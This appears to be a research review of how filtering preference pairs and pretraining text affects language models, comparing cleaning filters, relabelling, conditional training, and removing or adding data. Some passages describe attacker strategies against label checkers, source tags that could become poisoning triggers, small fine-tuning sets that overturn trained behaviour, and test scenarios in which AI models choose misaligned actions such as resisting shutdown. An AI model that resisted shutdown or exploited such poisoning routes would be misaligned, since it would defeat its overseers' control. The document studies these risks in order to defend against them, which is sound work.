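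Those tests concern noise, but an attacker would look for mistakes that the checkers share. If all four use the same language model, a story that fools one may fool the rest, so the second and third approvals add little. If the checkers instead specialise in different faults, a pair whose only fault is a false claim might fail the accuracy check but pass the other three, and a three-out-of-four rule would keep it.

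Provenance records list where each example came from and when. If a source turns out to be bad, a developer can use them to remove everything that came from it, including later copies like those of UltraFeedback's false scores, but the records don't identify poisoned examples by themselves. There is less evidence that they protect against deliberate attacks than there is for voting limits, because neither the arena simulations nor the checker experiments measured their effect.

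Clarke and colleagues' work also suggests keeping these records outside the text that the model reads, because a tag naming the source could itself become a trigger. They propose removing such tags and standardising templates before mixing data from different sources, but haven't tested whether this prevents the effect.

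## What filtering preference pairs does to the model

Bad pairs can come from mistakes, voters' tastes or deliberate manipulation, and developers often can't tell which. They usually run an automatic filter over the whole dataset, remove or relabel the pairs it flags, and train on the result. Models trained this way often improve, but the improvement doesn't always come from the filter finding wrong labels.

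### Ways to find suspect pairs

| Method | What it flags | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | Pairs where the judge prefers the rejected response | Imposes the judge's tastes |
| Reward model | Pairs where the chosen response scores only slightly higher than the rejected one, or lower | Confuses hard pairs with wrong ones |
| Simple rule | A narrow vote lead, for example, or a very short answer | Ignores what the answers say |
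| Influence on held-out data | Pairs that make the model worse at a trusted set of comparisons | Depends on the trusted set |

The developer can then remove a flagged pair, relabel it by swapping the chosen and rejected responses, or give it less weight, as some noise-tolerant losses do. Relabelling is the riskiest if the filter is wrong, because swapping a correct pair adds a bad example as well as losing a good one, while removing it only loses the good one.

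Suppose a trainer has six preference pairs from a forum and two filters. The first, a vote rule, keeps a pair if the chosen answer has at least twice as many votes as the rejected one. The second keeps a pair if a reward model scores the chosen answer higher.

| Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Votes | Score gap | Vote rule | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long do I boil an egg? | Gives times | "Until it's done" | 40 to 5 | +2.1 | Keep | Keep |
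| What is this rash? | A joke | Sound advice | 90 to 20 | −1.8 | Keep | Remove |
| Why does my Python sort fail? | Short and correct | Long and wrong | 12 to 4 | −0.6 | Keep | Remove |
| Is this proof valid? | Finds the error | Misses the error | 5 to 4 | +0.4 | Remove | Keep |
| "Help me" | Vague | Vague | 3 to 1 | −0.1 | Keep | Remove |
| Why is my sourdough flat? | Wrong | Correct | 3 to 2 | −1.2 | Remove | Remove |

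Both filters keep the egg pair and drop the sourdough pair, but they disagree on the rest. The vote rule keeps the joke because voters liked it, and drops the proof pair, which might teach the model more than any of the others. The reward model drops the joke but also rejects the correct Python answer, perhaps because it scores long answers higher. A trainer who keeps only the pairs that both filters accept is left with just the egg question, which most models can already answer.

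Relabelling the four pairs that the reward model flags would correct the rash and sourdough pairs but mislabel the Python pair. It would not improve the "Help me" pair, because neither answer is worth preferring.

### Thirteen filters compared

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 filters in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They applied each filter to four datasets, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the chosen answers in the remaining pairs, and then trained it on those pairs with DPO. They scored the resulting models' answers with a reward model that none of the filters used.

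Two filters use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. They divide an answer's perplexity given the prompt by its perplexity without the prompt. A ratio above 1 means the prompt doesn't help to predict the answer. Two others score only the prompts and keep the 6,000 that rank highest for complexity or for variety of topics.

The table gives the average reward. Where a filter has two versions, the first number is for removal and the second for relabelling.

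| Filter | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o disagrees with the label | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Smallest score gaps, from reward models trained on the same dataset | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| All of six public reward models disagree | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
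| Most of the six disagree | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
| Perplexity ratio, chosen against rejected | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |
| Perplexity ratio, chosen only | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Varied prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Removing the pairs that most of the six reward models disagreed with gave the highest reward on all four datasets. Across eight training methods and four datasets, this filtering raised the average reward in 30 of 32 cases, even with a loss designed to correct for wrong labels. Across five base models, it did so in 15 of 20 cases, and all five failures were on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2.

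Some of the other results are hard to explain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models disagreed with halved the reward, yet removing those pairs and many more raised it well above the starting point. Scoring the same answers with two other reward models showed the same pattern, so the scoring isn't the cause. The training may be, since Yeh and Li report only one score for each setting.

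GPT-4o also compared each filtered model's answers to 200 prompts with the unfiltered model's. Yeh and Li report how often the filtered model won or tied, and treat anything above 50% as an improvement. But if 30% of comparisons are ties, two equally good models each score 65%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 filters scored between 58% and 69%, although ten of them lowered the average reward.

The complex-prompt filter kept less than 4% of HH-RLHF's training pairs without using the labels, but the model trained on them won or tied 76% of comparisons on that dataset, more than with any other filter. Complex prompts may be unusually instructive, or this training recipe may work better with less data. Training on 6,000 random pairs would help separate these explanations, but Yeh and Li's only baseline is the full, unfiltered dataset.

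### One judge or several?

Yeh and Li conclude that several judges work better than one. They inspected pairs on which GPT-4o and the committee of reward models disagreed, and found that the two answers were usually similar in quality. They argue that when both answers are harmful, GPT-4o has to pick one and so keeps about half of such pairs, while the committee's votes are split and the pair is more likely to be removed.

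The arithmetic doesn't support this. The filter removes a pair only if at least four of the six models disagree with its label. If each model votes at random on a pair, that happens 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer such pairs than GPT-4o. The committee probably did better for another reason, such as the skill of its members, which all ranked highly on RewardBench.

### When relabelling works

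Removal gave a higher average reward than relabelling in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. Yeh and Li give a convincing reason, based on reading 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Neither answer to such a prompt is much good, so relabelling the pair doesn't help. Some of the other flagged pairs had correct labels, which relabelling would reverse.

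Two of the four exceptions came from the filter that required all six models to disagree. That makes sense, because a unanimous verdict is more likely to be right.

Relabelling also works well when every bad pair is a good pair with its label reversed. Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, created such data by flipping 10% to 40% of the labels at random. They trained a helper model on about 50 clean pairs and compared its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, on each chosen and rejected answer. If the chosen answer has much higher perplexity, the label is probably wrong. They then repeatedly retrained the helper on the clearest cases, reversing the suspect labels, until correct and incorrect labels formed two separate groups.

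A policy trained on the corrected data ranked answers more accurately than policies trained with plain DPO, label smoothing or the unbiased correction. But this data contained none of the vague prompts that Yeh and Li found in HelpSteer2.

The second Skywork dataset shows how accurate a filter has to be. Liu and colleagues asked people to check samples of the pairs that different filters kept or relabelled.

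| Filter | People agree with the kept label | People agree with the reversed label |
|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, 8B | 69% | 57% |
| Older Skywork model, 27B | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Two newer models, one trained only on human-verified labels | 86% | 92% |

If reversed labels are right 57% of the time and the errors are random, about 51 relabelled pairs provide as much training signal as one clean pair. If the labels are right 92% of the time, only about 1.4 pairs are needed. Relabelling with the weak filter therefore adds almost nothing, and it could make the model worse if the filter's errors are concentrated in one kind of question.

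Combining the two older models didn't help either. Both learned from the same 80,000 pairs, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

Relabelling LMArena's votes on refusals succeeded for a different reason: the team reversed one recognisable group of votes after examining it.

### Choosing from five datasets

Djuhera and colleagues checked the preference labels in five public datasets by scoring the answers with a reward model, FsfairX. In the Tulu 3 mixture, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, its scores matched the labels in only 70–80% of pairs. The match rate was higher in a dataset of programming answers, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to recognise.

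FsfairX is described as independent, but it was trained on some of the same data, so the true disagreement may be greater. A disagreement also doesn't always mean the label is wrong. HelpSteer, for example, contains many pairs of nearly identical answers.

To make UltraMix, the team had a language model rate each prompt's quality and difficulty and label its task type. They kept a pair only if the prompt was rated good or excellent and not rated very easy, FsfairX scored the chosen answer above the rejected one, and the chosen answer's score was above the bottom quarter for its dataset. For programming data, that score had to be in the top fifth. They also removed duplicates, which left 170,000 pairs.

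This version barely beat the Tulu mixture and did worse at programming and following instructions. The team therefore added about 17,000 pairs, mainly in mathematics and programming, and then 3,000 more on general information and reasoning. Those 3,000 had prompts of only average quality, which the original filter had rejected.

The final dataset, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs and is 30% smaller than the Tulu mixture. Training on UltraMix instead of the Tulu mixture raised the Llama model's average score across 14 benchmarks from 54.0 to 56.0 and the Qwen model's from 59.6 to 62.1. UltraMix also beat the best single dataset on six other models.

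Adding the last 3,000 pairs improved the average for all eight models, so the filter had been excluding useful data. However, the published proportions imply that UltraMix gained about 11,000 information-seeking pairs in this step, which doesn't fit the description. The team also chose what to add after seeing its benchmark results and then used the same benchmarks for the final comparison, so some of the improvement may be specific to those tests.

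The team also tested parts of the recipe separately:

| Training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu mixture, unfiltered | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| Five datasets, reward-model check only | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| Five datasets, prompt-quality check only | 53.3 | 58.2 |
| Five datasets, every step except the reward-model check | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| UltraMix | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The reward-model check by itself gave the worst results here. But it raised the average score by 0.5 to 1.5 points every time the team applied it to a single dataset. The check may have left the combined data with a poor balance of tasks. Combining the datasets may also have done harm that the check couldn't undo, but the team didn't test this by training on the unfiltered combination. In a similar experiment with a larger collection, Liu and colleagues found that a reward model trained on nearly all the popular preference datasets scored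 slightly lower than one trained on the best of them.

### Skywork's two datasets

The first Skywork dataset began with 378,000 public pairs, most of them from the machine-written Magpie collections. Liu and colleagues ranked the Magpie pairs by the average score that ArmoRM gave the two answers. They kept the top 30% in mathematics and in programming and the top 10% in other categories. This helped shrink the dataset to about 80,000 pairs.

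The smaller dataset of 80,000 pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score from 91.8 to 92.5 and the larger model's from 92.6 to 93.8. Training on a well-known collection of 700,000 pairs gave scores of only 86.9 and 88.1. The smaller dataset shared thousands of prompts with RewardBench, but removing most of the overlap didn't lower the scores.

Further filtering raised the scores to 95.5 and 96.8. The team held those models back for more testing because it couldn't tell whether they were better reward models or had overfitted to RewardBench.

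For the second dataset, Liu and colleagues collected 40 million public pairs and kept 26 million. The work had two stages:

1. People checked fewer than 500,000 pairs. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. A reward model trained on labels from language models, and the team looked for pairs similar to those it got wrong. Language models labelled these new pairs after seeing similar examples that people had labelled. The team repeated this eight times and accumulated about a million pairs.
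2. Reward models and language models filtered the remaining tens of millions without further human work. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a label, the pair needed no relabelling by a language model. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check.

In a test of one round, human filtering raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering with language models alone raised it by 0.1. The gain from human filtering also depended on the procedure. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, while those who followed the full procedure with search engines and other tools added 3.2.

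After eight rounds, an early version of the dataset gave these scores:

| Data | Without relabelled pairs | With relabelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Unfiltered | 72.2 | – |

Without human guidance, relabelling lowered the score at seven of the nine points the team measured. This is consistent with the human checks of relabelled pairs and largely resolves the conflict with Yeh and Li, whose filters also had no human guidance.

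The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. A second model, also trained on relabelled pairs from the 14 million the team had discarded, averaged 88.6. Part of that gain may be an artefact, because the second model's lead on JudgeBench disappeared when Zhilin Wang removed an irrelevant formatting instruction from the questions.

The first of these models also produced better policies. A Llama policy trained by reinforcement learning with this reward model averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 when trained with the older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model. A Qwen policy averaged 52.3 and 49.0, respectively.

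### Filtering users instead of pairs

A chatbot company can also judge the people who supply the labels. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user answers from two different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's answer more often than people who click at random. If p is the share of all people who would prefer the stronger model's answer, then

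chance that the user picks it = ½ + η(p − ½)

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If p averages 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a user with η = 0.2 about 27 times. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies among users and then each person's own level.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users who made 50 comparisons each, using a Skywork reward model to supply the choices of an attentive user. Training with DPO on comparisons from only the most attentive 80% of users, instead of all of them, raised the policy's win rate against the untrained model by 1 to 6 percentage points in all four main tests, in one case from 58% to 64%.

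One test also checks the effect of using less data. When both answers came from the same model, attentive and careless users looked alike, so the filter removed a roughly random fifth of users. The win rate stayed at 59%, which suggests that the gains in other tests came from removing careless users rather than from having fewer pairs.

Real users are harder to judge than simulated ones. Someone who reads carefully but prefers short answers may keep choosing the weaker model if its answers are shorter, and the formula would count that person as careless. The method also wouldn't work on anonymous forum votes.

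### The same pair can help one model and harm another

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) measures a pair's value by its effect on the model. The direct way to measure this effect is to train once with the pair and once without it, then compare the two models on held-out comparisons. Doing this for every pair would take far too long, so an influence function estimates the result from gradients. These show how a small training step on the pair would change the model's performance on the held-out comparisons.

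This assumes that the held-out comparisons are a perfect guide to what the model should learn. The paper finds that the ordinary measure overrates some pairs, so it introduces a truncated version to reduce the problem.

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (ICLR 2026) concludes that a pair's quality depends on the model being trained. For example, a pair that rewards a refusal might help a model that complies too readily and harm one that already refuses too much. The paper proposes two model-dependent scores that take less compute. Because the scores make different errors, the paper combines them, and it reports better alignment with less data.

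A selection of preference pairs that suits one model may not suit the next, which is a problem for anyone who publishes a filtered dataset. When Liu and colleagues built the first Skywork dataset, they found that adding a full set of difficult safety pairs reduced their reward model's general accuracy by more than it improved safety. They kept only the safety pairs that an earlier version of the model had ranked correctly. This improved safety with little loss of general accuracy, but a stronger model might have learned from the pairs they dropped.

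### What a filter throws away

A filter passes on the preferences of the model that scores the pairs. Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model higher than answers from 70-billion-parameter models. They corrected for this by subtracting 0.1 from the smaller model's scores, a value they didn't try to optimise. ArmoRM had also chosen the preferred answer in every Magpie pair, so its scores determined both the labels of these pairs and which of them stayed. Magpie pairs make up 73% of the finished dataset.

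Yeh and Li warn that automatic cleaning may remove minority views. Suppose 60% of people prefer lists and 40% prefer paragraphs. A reward model trained on their votes learns a score gap of log(60/40), or about 0.4. If a filter that favors lists removes 90% of the pairs that paragraphs won, lists win 94% of the remaining pairs, and the gap rises to 2.7. The filtered data makes a mild preference look nearly unanimous, although none of the removed labels was wrong.

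Filtering can also remove hard pairs. Several of Yeh and Li's filters drop the pairs with the smallest score gaps, while *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs with small gaps, measured using a model trained with DPO. Training on its selections often matches training on the full dataset, with far fewer examples. Both approaches can make sense, because a strongly negative gap suggests a wrong label, while a small positive one may mean that the label is right and the model can still learn from the pair.

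It is less clear whether pairs of mediocre answers are worth keeping. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) made six modified versions of UltraFeedback to separate the effect of the chosen answer's quality from that of the gap between the two answers, and found that the chosen answer's quality mattered much more. The DPO loss compares two answers, so a model should still learn something from a poor answer paired with a worse one, but this result is evidence against relying on that.

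But the chosen answer doesn't have to be better than anything the model can write. Tan and colleagues used web documents to judge pairs of Mistral's own answers, and Mistral's win rate still roughly doubled. Tian and colleagues similarly found that training a model on comparisons between its own drafts of biographies left it with fewer than half as many unsupported claims as training it to imitate those drafts. A filter that kept only examples with excellent chosen answers might have discarded many of these pairs.

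Mediocre pairs are probably even more important for reward models. Early in its training, a policy produces many mediocre answers, and the reward model has to score the slightly better ones higher.

### What would a fair test look like?

Most of these experiments compare a filtered dataset with the full one. That shows whether the filtered data works better, but not why. Three more training sets would help to answer that question:

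| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A random subset of the same size | Whether the filter's choices matter, or just the amount of data |
| A random subset with the same mix of topics and answer lengths | Whether the filter found bad labels or just changed the mix |
| The removed pairs by themselves | Whether they really teach the wrong preferences |

All the models should train for the same number of steps, and the team should repeat each run with several random subsets. Chance can move a win rate based on 200 prompts by about six points in either direction, which is as large as many of the differences between filters.

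The developer should choose the filter's threshold on separate data. For the methods that remove a fixed share of pairs, Yeh and Li tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and reported the best result, which favours those methods. They recommend removing 20–30%, but on UltraFeedback the average reward fell steadily as the score-gap filter removed more pairs.

The final judge also has to differ from the filter. If both score long answers higher, the filter will favour pairs in which the longer answer won, the policy will learn to write longer answers, and the judge's scores will rise even if the answers are no better. The reward model that scored Yeh and Li's results may be connected to the filter through Skywork. Liu and colleagues list the work behind that reward model among the projects that used the Skywork dataset, and one member of the winning committee is a Skywork model.

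This probably doesn't explain the committee's success, because the committee also came first on all four datasets when scored by a reward model built to resist superficial biases, and GPT-4o didn't favour its own filter as the judge. Still, the only human check covered 50 pairs of answers from one dataset.

People should also inspect samples of the kept and removed pairs, as Liu and colleagues did, because they can't tell from a better final score how many correct labels a filter threw away. They should break down the results by topic and by groups of annotators who disagree, or a loss for a minority could disappear in the average.

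The extra training needn't take much compute. Yeh and Li trained each model in less than three and a half hours on four GPUs, while scoring HH-RLHF with the committee took up to six hours on the same hardware.

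## What filtering pretraining text does to the model

Every policy and reward model begins as a language model trained on billions of words of public text, which shapes its behaviour before any preference training. A developer who dislikes some of the text can remove it, rewrite it, label it as good or bad, or add better text. Removing a web page can take away more than the single judgement in a preference pair, because the page may also contain facts and examples that a model might need to recognise bad behaviour.

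The experiments seem to contradict each other. Removing harmful text made some models safer and others less safe.

### Labelling text as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens. The method that worked best overall was conditional training, which keeps the bad text but labels it:

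1. A program splits each document into sentences, and a classifier scores each sentence, for example for toxicity.
2. The program puts a marker meaning "good" in front of every sentence that passes a threshold and a marker meaning "bad" in front of the rest. The model learns to predict the markers and the text together.
3. When using the model, the developer starts with the "good" marker, so the model continues with the kind of sentence that followed this marker in training.

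The model can therefore learn facts and grammar from an abusive forum post without imitating the abuse. Askell and colleagues had used the words "good" and "bad" in a similar way with forum answers.

Conditional training cut the average toxicity score of the model's writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the results, which may make the method look more effective than it is. Dropping the worst documents also worked well, but in two of the three tasks it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method did.

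Korbak and colleagues also tested whether the markers could be left until fine-tuning. They took models trained normally on half or nine tenths of the text and used markers only for the remainder. In a task about not revealing personal information, the error score was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers for the last half, and 0.0023 with markers for the last tenth. The models given markers later were trained on fewer of them, so the result may partly reflect the amount of feedback. But even a tenth of the training text is far more than developers normally use for fine-tuning.

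### Removing hazardous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8–9% of documents, and they replaced the removed text with other text. A less strict filter sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier for a second check.

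The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on a test that had them rate each possible answer separately. Researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens about the missing subject. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, whereas a few hundred steps can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining.

Filtered models can still use information that someone gives them, and they did well when the team supplied a passage containing the answer. The team also added false biology text to confuse the model further, but this often raised its test scores, possibly because the text made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

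In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They hid only the medical words and phrases in the training documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Dropping whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the computing power. The effect of filtering words and phrases grew with model size, which is encouraging for using the method on larger models.

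### Removing or rewriting harmful text

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that removing unsafe text backfired when done alone. The team scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. Another model rewrote text scored 1 to 3 to explain its risks. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Text scored 4 or 5 became conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then articles about why such requests are wrong.

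All the models then received the same kind of instruction training, including examples of refusals, and afterwards looked similarly safe. Differences emerged after further fine-tuning on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
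| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added and used to steer answers | 8.4% |

The tags work somewhat like the markers in conditional training. The program scatters them through unsafe text, and when the model writes an answer, a search procedure discards the drafts most likely to lead to a tag. Teaching the tags only during instruction training left the success rate at about 30%.

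Most of the improvement came from what the team added. Only the comparison between the first two rows isolates the effect of removal. The five-point difference, with just one model in each row, is weak evidence that removal does harm, but better evidence that it didn't help. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on models from the same project and found that the filtered ones weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning.

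Several of the same researchers then tested when to introduce the rewritten text and refusals in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained four models on safe text, adding this material from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. With ordinary sampling, the model that saw only safe text was the least safe even before instruction training, and starting at 20% or 60% worked best. The other three models had also read thousands of examples of how to refuse, so this doesn't show that removing unsafe text was itself harmful.

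### Toxic text that made later correction easier

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The most effective was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while the model writes. The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

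| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The toxic text made the uncorrected model worse but improved every corrected model. The benefit was largest at around 10–15% toxic text, depending on the method, and shrank beyond that.

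Li and colleagues think that a model trained on plenty of abusive text represents toxicity more distinctly from other ideas, so a correction can target it without disturbing much else. They found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from a model's internal activity when its training data included 4chan text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) had already reported that models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic writing but were the worst at recognising toxicity.

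The models trained on 4chan posts were also trained on more text in total, because the team added the posts to a fixed amount of clean text. Adding the same number of polite forum posts instead would show whether the abuse itself mattered. The gain in resistance to deliberate attacks is also less certain. With strong steering, attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% of the time against the model trained with 4chan posts, a gap that could be chance with 200 prompts.

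### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Public text also describes AI systems, often as villains. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models imitate these descriptions. It compared a baseline, the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, with three other models. One was trained without most text about AI, which removed 8–9% of the data. The other two were trained on extra machine-written documents, which made up about 1% of the training text. In one set of documents, AI systems behave badly, for example by resisting shutdown. In the other set, they consider behaving badly but decide against it.

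Each of the 4,174 test questions offers an AI assistant two actions, one of them misaligned. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any later training.

| Pretraining text | Questions that the documents cover | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

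Adding good examples therefore worked much better than removing bad ones. The first column is close to training on the test, since each question had thousands of documents about similar situations, but the second column shows that the effect carried over to new questions. The baseline is harder to interpret because guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% score may mean it had little preference either way, rather than that it had learned to behave badly.

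After instruction training and DPO, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, which resembles the 4chan result.

The good examples can be added late in pretraining. Including them only in the last 1% gave 15.2% after later training, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout, and required about a tenth as many documents.

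### A stress test

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) looked for the limits of adding documents late in pretraining, which had become a popular alignment method. It used models of up to 110 billion parameters, whose task was to choose crews for trading ships. Some models trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit lead to the same choice.

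When the two motives later conflicted, the largest model with charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. The rate fell to 13% after the team changed 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, to ones in which profit wins.

The 2% of examples could have this effect because the other 98% gave no information about which motive was right, so all the fine-tuning evidence on that question favoured profit. The LMArena votes on refusals had a similarly large effect for their number.

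This helps explain why the effect of the good examples lasted in *Alignment Pretraining*. According to Tice and colleagues, the later safety training mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests, so little in it would have changed the model's attitude toward resisting shutdown. Real preference data may be more likely to undo the effect, especially if voters or annotators consistently reward something the documents warn against.

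Baines and colleagues found two more weaknesses. When fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules, the documents raised the largest model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, which is useful but unreliable. When they trained a 26-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning instead of imitation of examples, the documents' advantage shrank from 34 points to 8. The model still endorsed the charter when asked about it, so the damage from the 164 examples didn't show in ordinary conversation, and a developer has to test what the model does to find it.

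### Why removal helps in some experiments and hurts in others

The table compares the experiments that removed text or, in the 4chan case, left it out. "Helped" means the model knew or did less of what the researchers wanted to prevent.

| Experiment | Text removed or left out | What the test measured | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology | Knowledge | Helped | Helped |
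| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Knowledge | Helped | Helped |
| Tice and colleagues | Discussion of AI | Choice of misaligned actions | Helped | – |
| Li and colleagues | 4chan posts | Toxic writing | Helped | Hurt |
| Maini and colleagues | All text with any safety concern | Compliance with harmful requests | – | Hurt slightly |

Results from models tested before later training agree. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a well-controlled example with small models, dropping the 3.4% of sentences that were toxic or hateful clearly reduced bias, while dropping the same number of harmless sentences reduced it much less. Having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences also reduced bias only a little, perhaps because the rewriting model introduced its own biases.

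The disagreement appears after later training and depends on what the text taught. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that removing text works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. A model can't work out the details of a laboratory method from unrelated pages, but it can produce an insult without having read 4chan because the words appear everywhere. Later training then has to teach the model which uses of those words to avoid, which is easier if it has seen examples of abuse.

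This explanation fits most of the evidence, but results on refusals complicate it. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained on text with only medical words removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals, whereas the model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. So even when filtering keeps knowledge from a model, the filtering method can make the model harder to control.

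Rathi and Radford think refusal is easier to teach for a missing subject than for toxicity, because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A drawback of this shortcut is that their filtered models were poor at distinguishing one medical field from another, so a developer couldn't easily allow questions about neurology while refusing those about infectious disease.

Nobody has yet removed hazardous facts from one copy of a dataset and toxic language from another, trained a model on each, and given both models the same later training and tests. So differences in model size, filter and fine-tuning could explain part of the disagreement. For now, the evidence favours removing dangerous technical knowledge and keeping some examples of bad behaviour, provided that later training addresses that behaviour directly.

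### What removal cost in ability

Narrow filters have little effect on a model's other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out hazardous biology and saw no loss in unrelated subjects. Their filter used less than 1% of the computing power for training. Removing medical words slightly reduced knowledge of general biology but not of other subjects. Removing discussion of AI lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 49% to 48%.

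Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the same average at least as much as filtering did, to 45% when the documents appeared throughout pretraining and to 47% when they appeared late. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so part of the difference may be chance.

Broad filters may remove more factual knowledge than average benchmark scores show. In the timing experiment by Sam and colleagues, the model trained only on safe text averaged 36.1% on seven benchmarks, close to the 37.2% of the model trained with rewritten text from the start. But on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the safe-only model scored 6.0% and the other scored 12.7%. Pages about wars and crimes contain many facts, and rewriting can preserve facts that removal loses. In the 4chan experiment, including 10% toxic text raised the error in predicting ordinary web text only slightly, from 2.60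 to 2.62.

Developers also remove text because it is badly written or uninformative. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found that these quality filters improved models even when they removed more than a tenth of the data. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, question whether this still holds when a developer has plenty of computing power but is running short of text. They found little web text of the kind most likely to do harm, such as false pages that look like good ones. They studied models' ability, so a filter might still be worth using for safety even if it isn't for quality.
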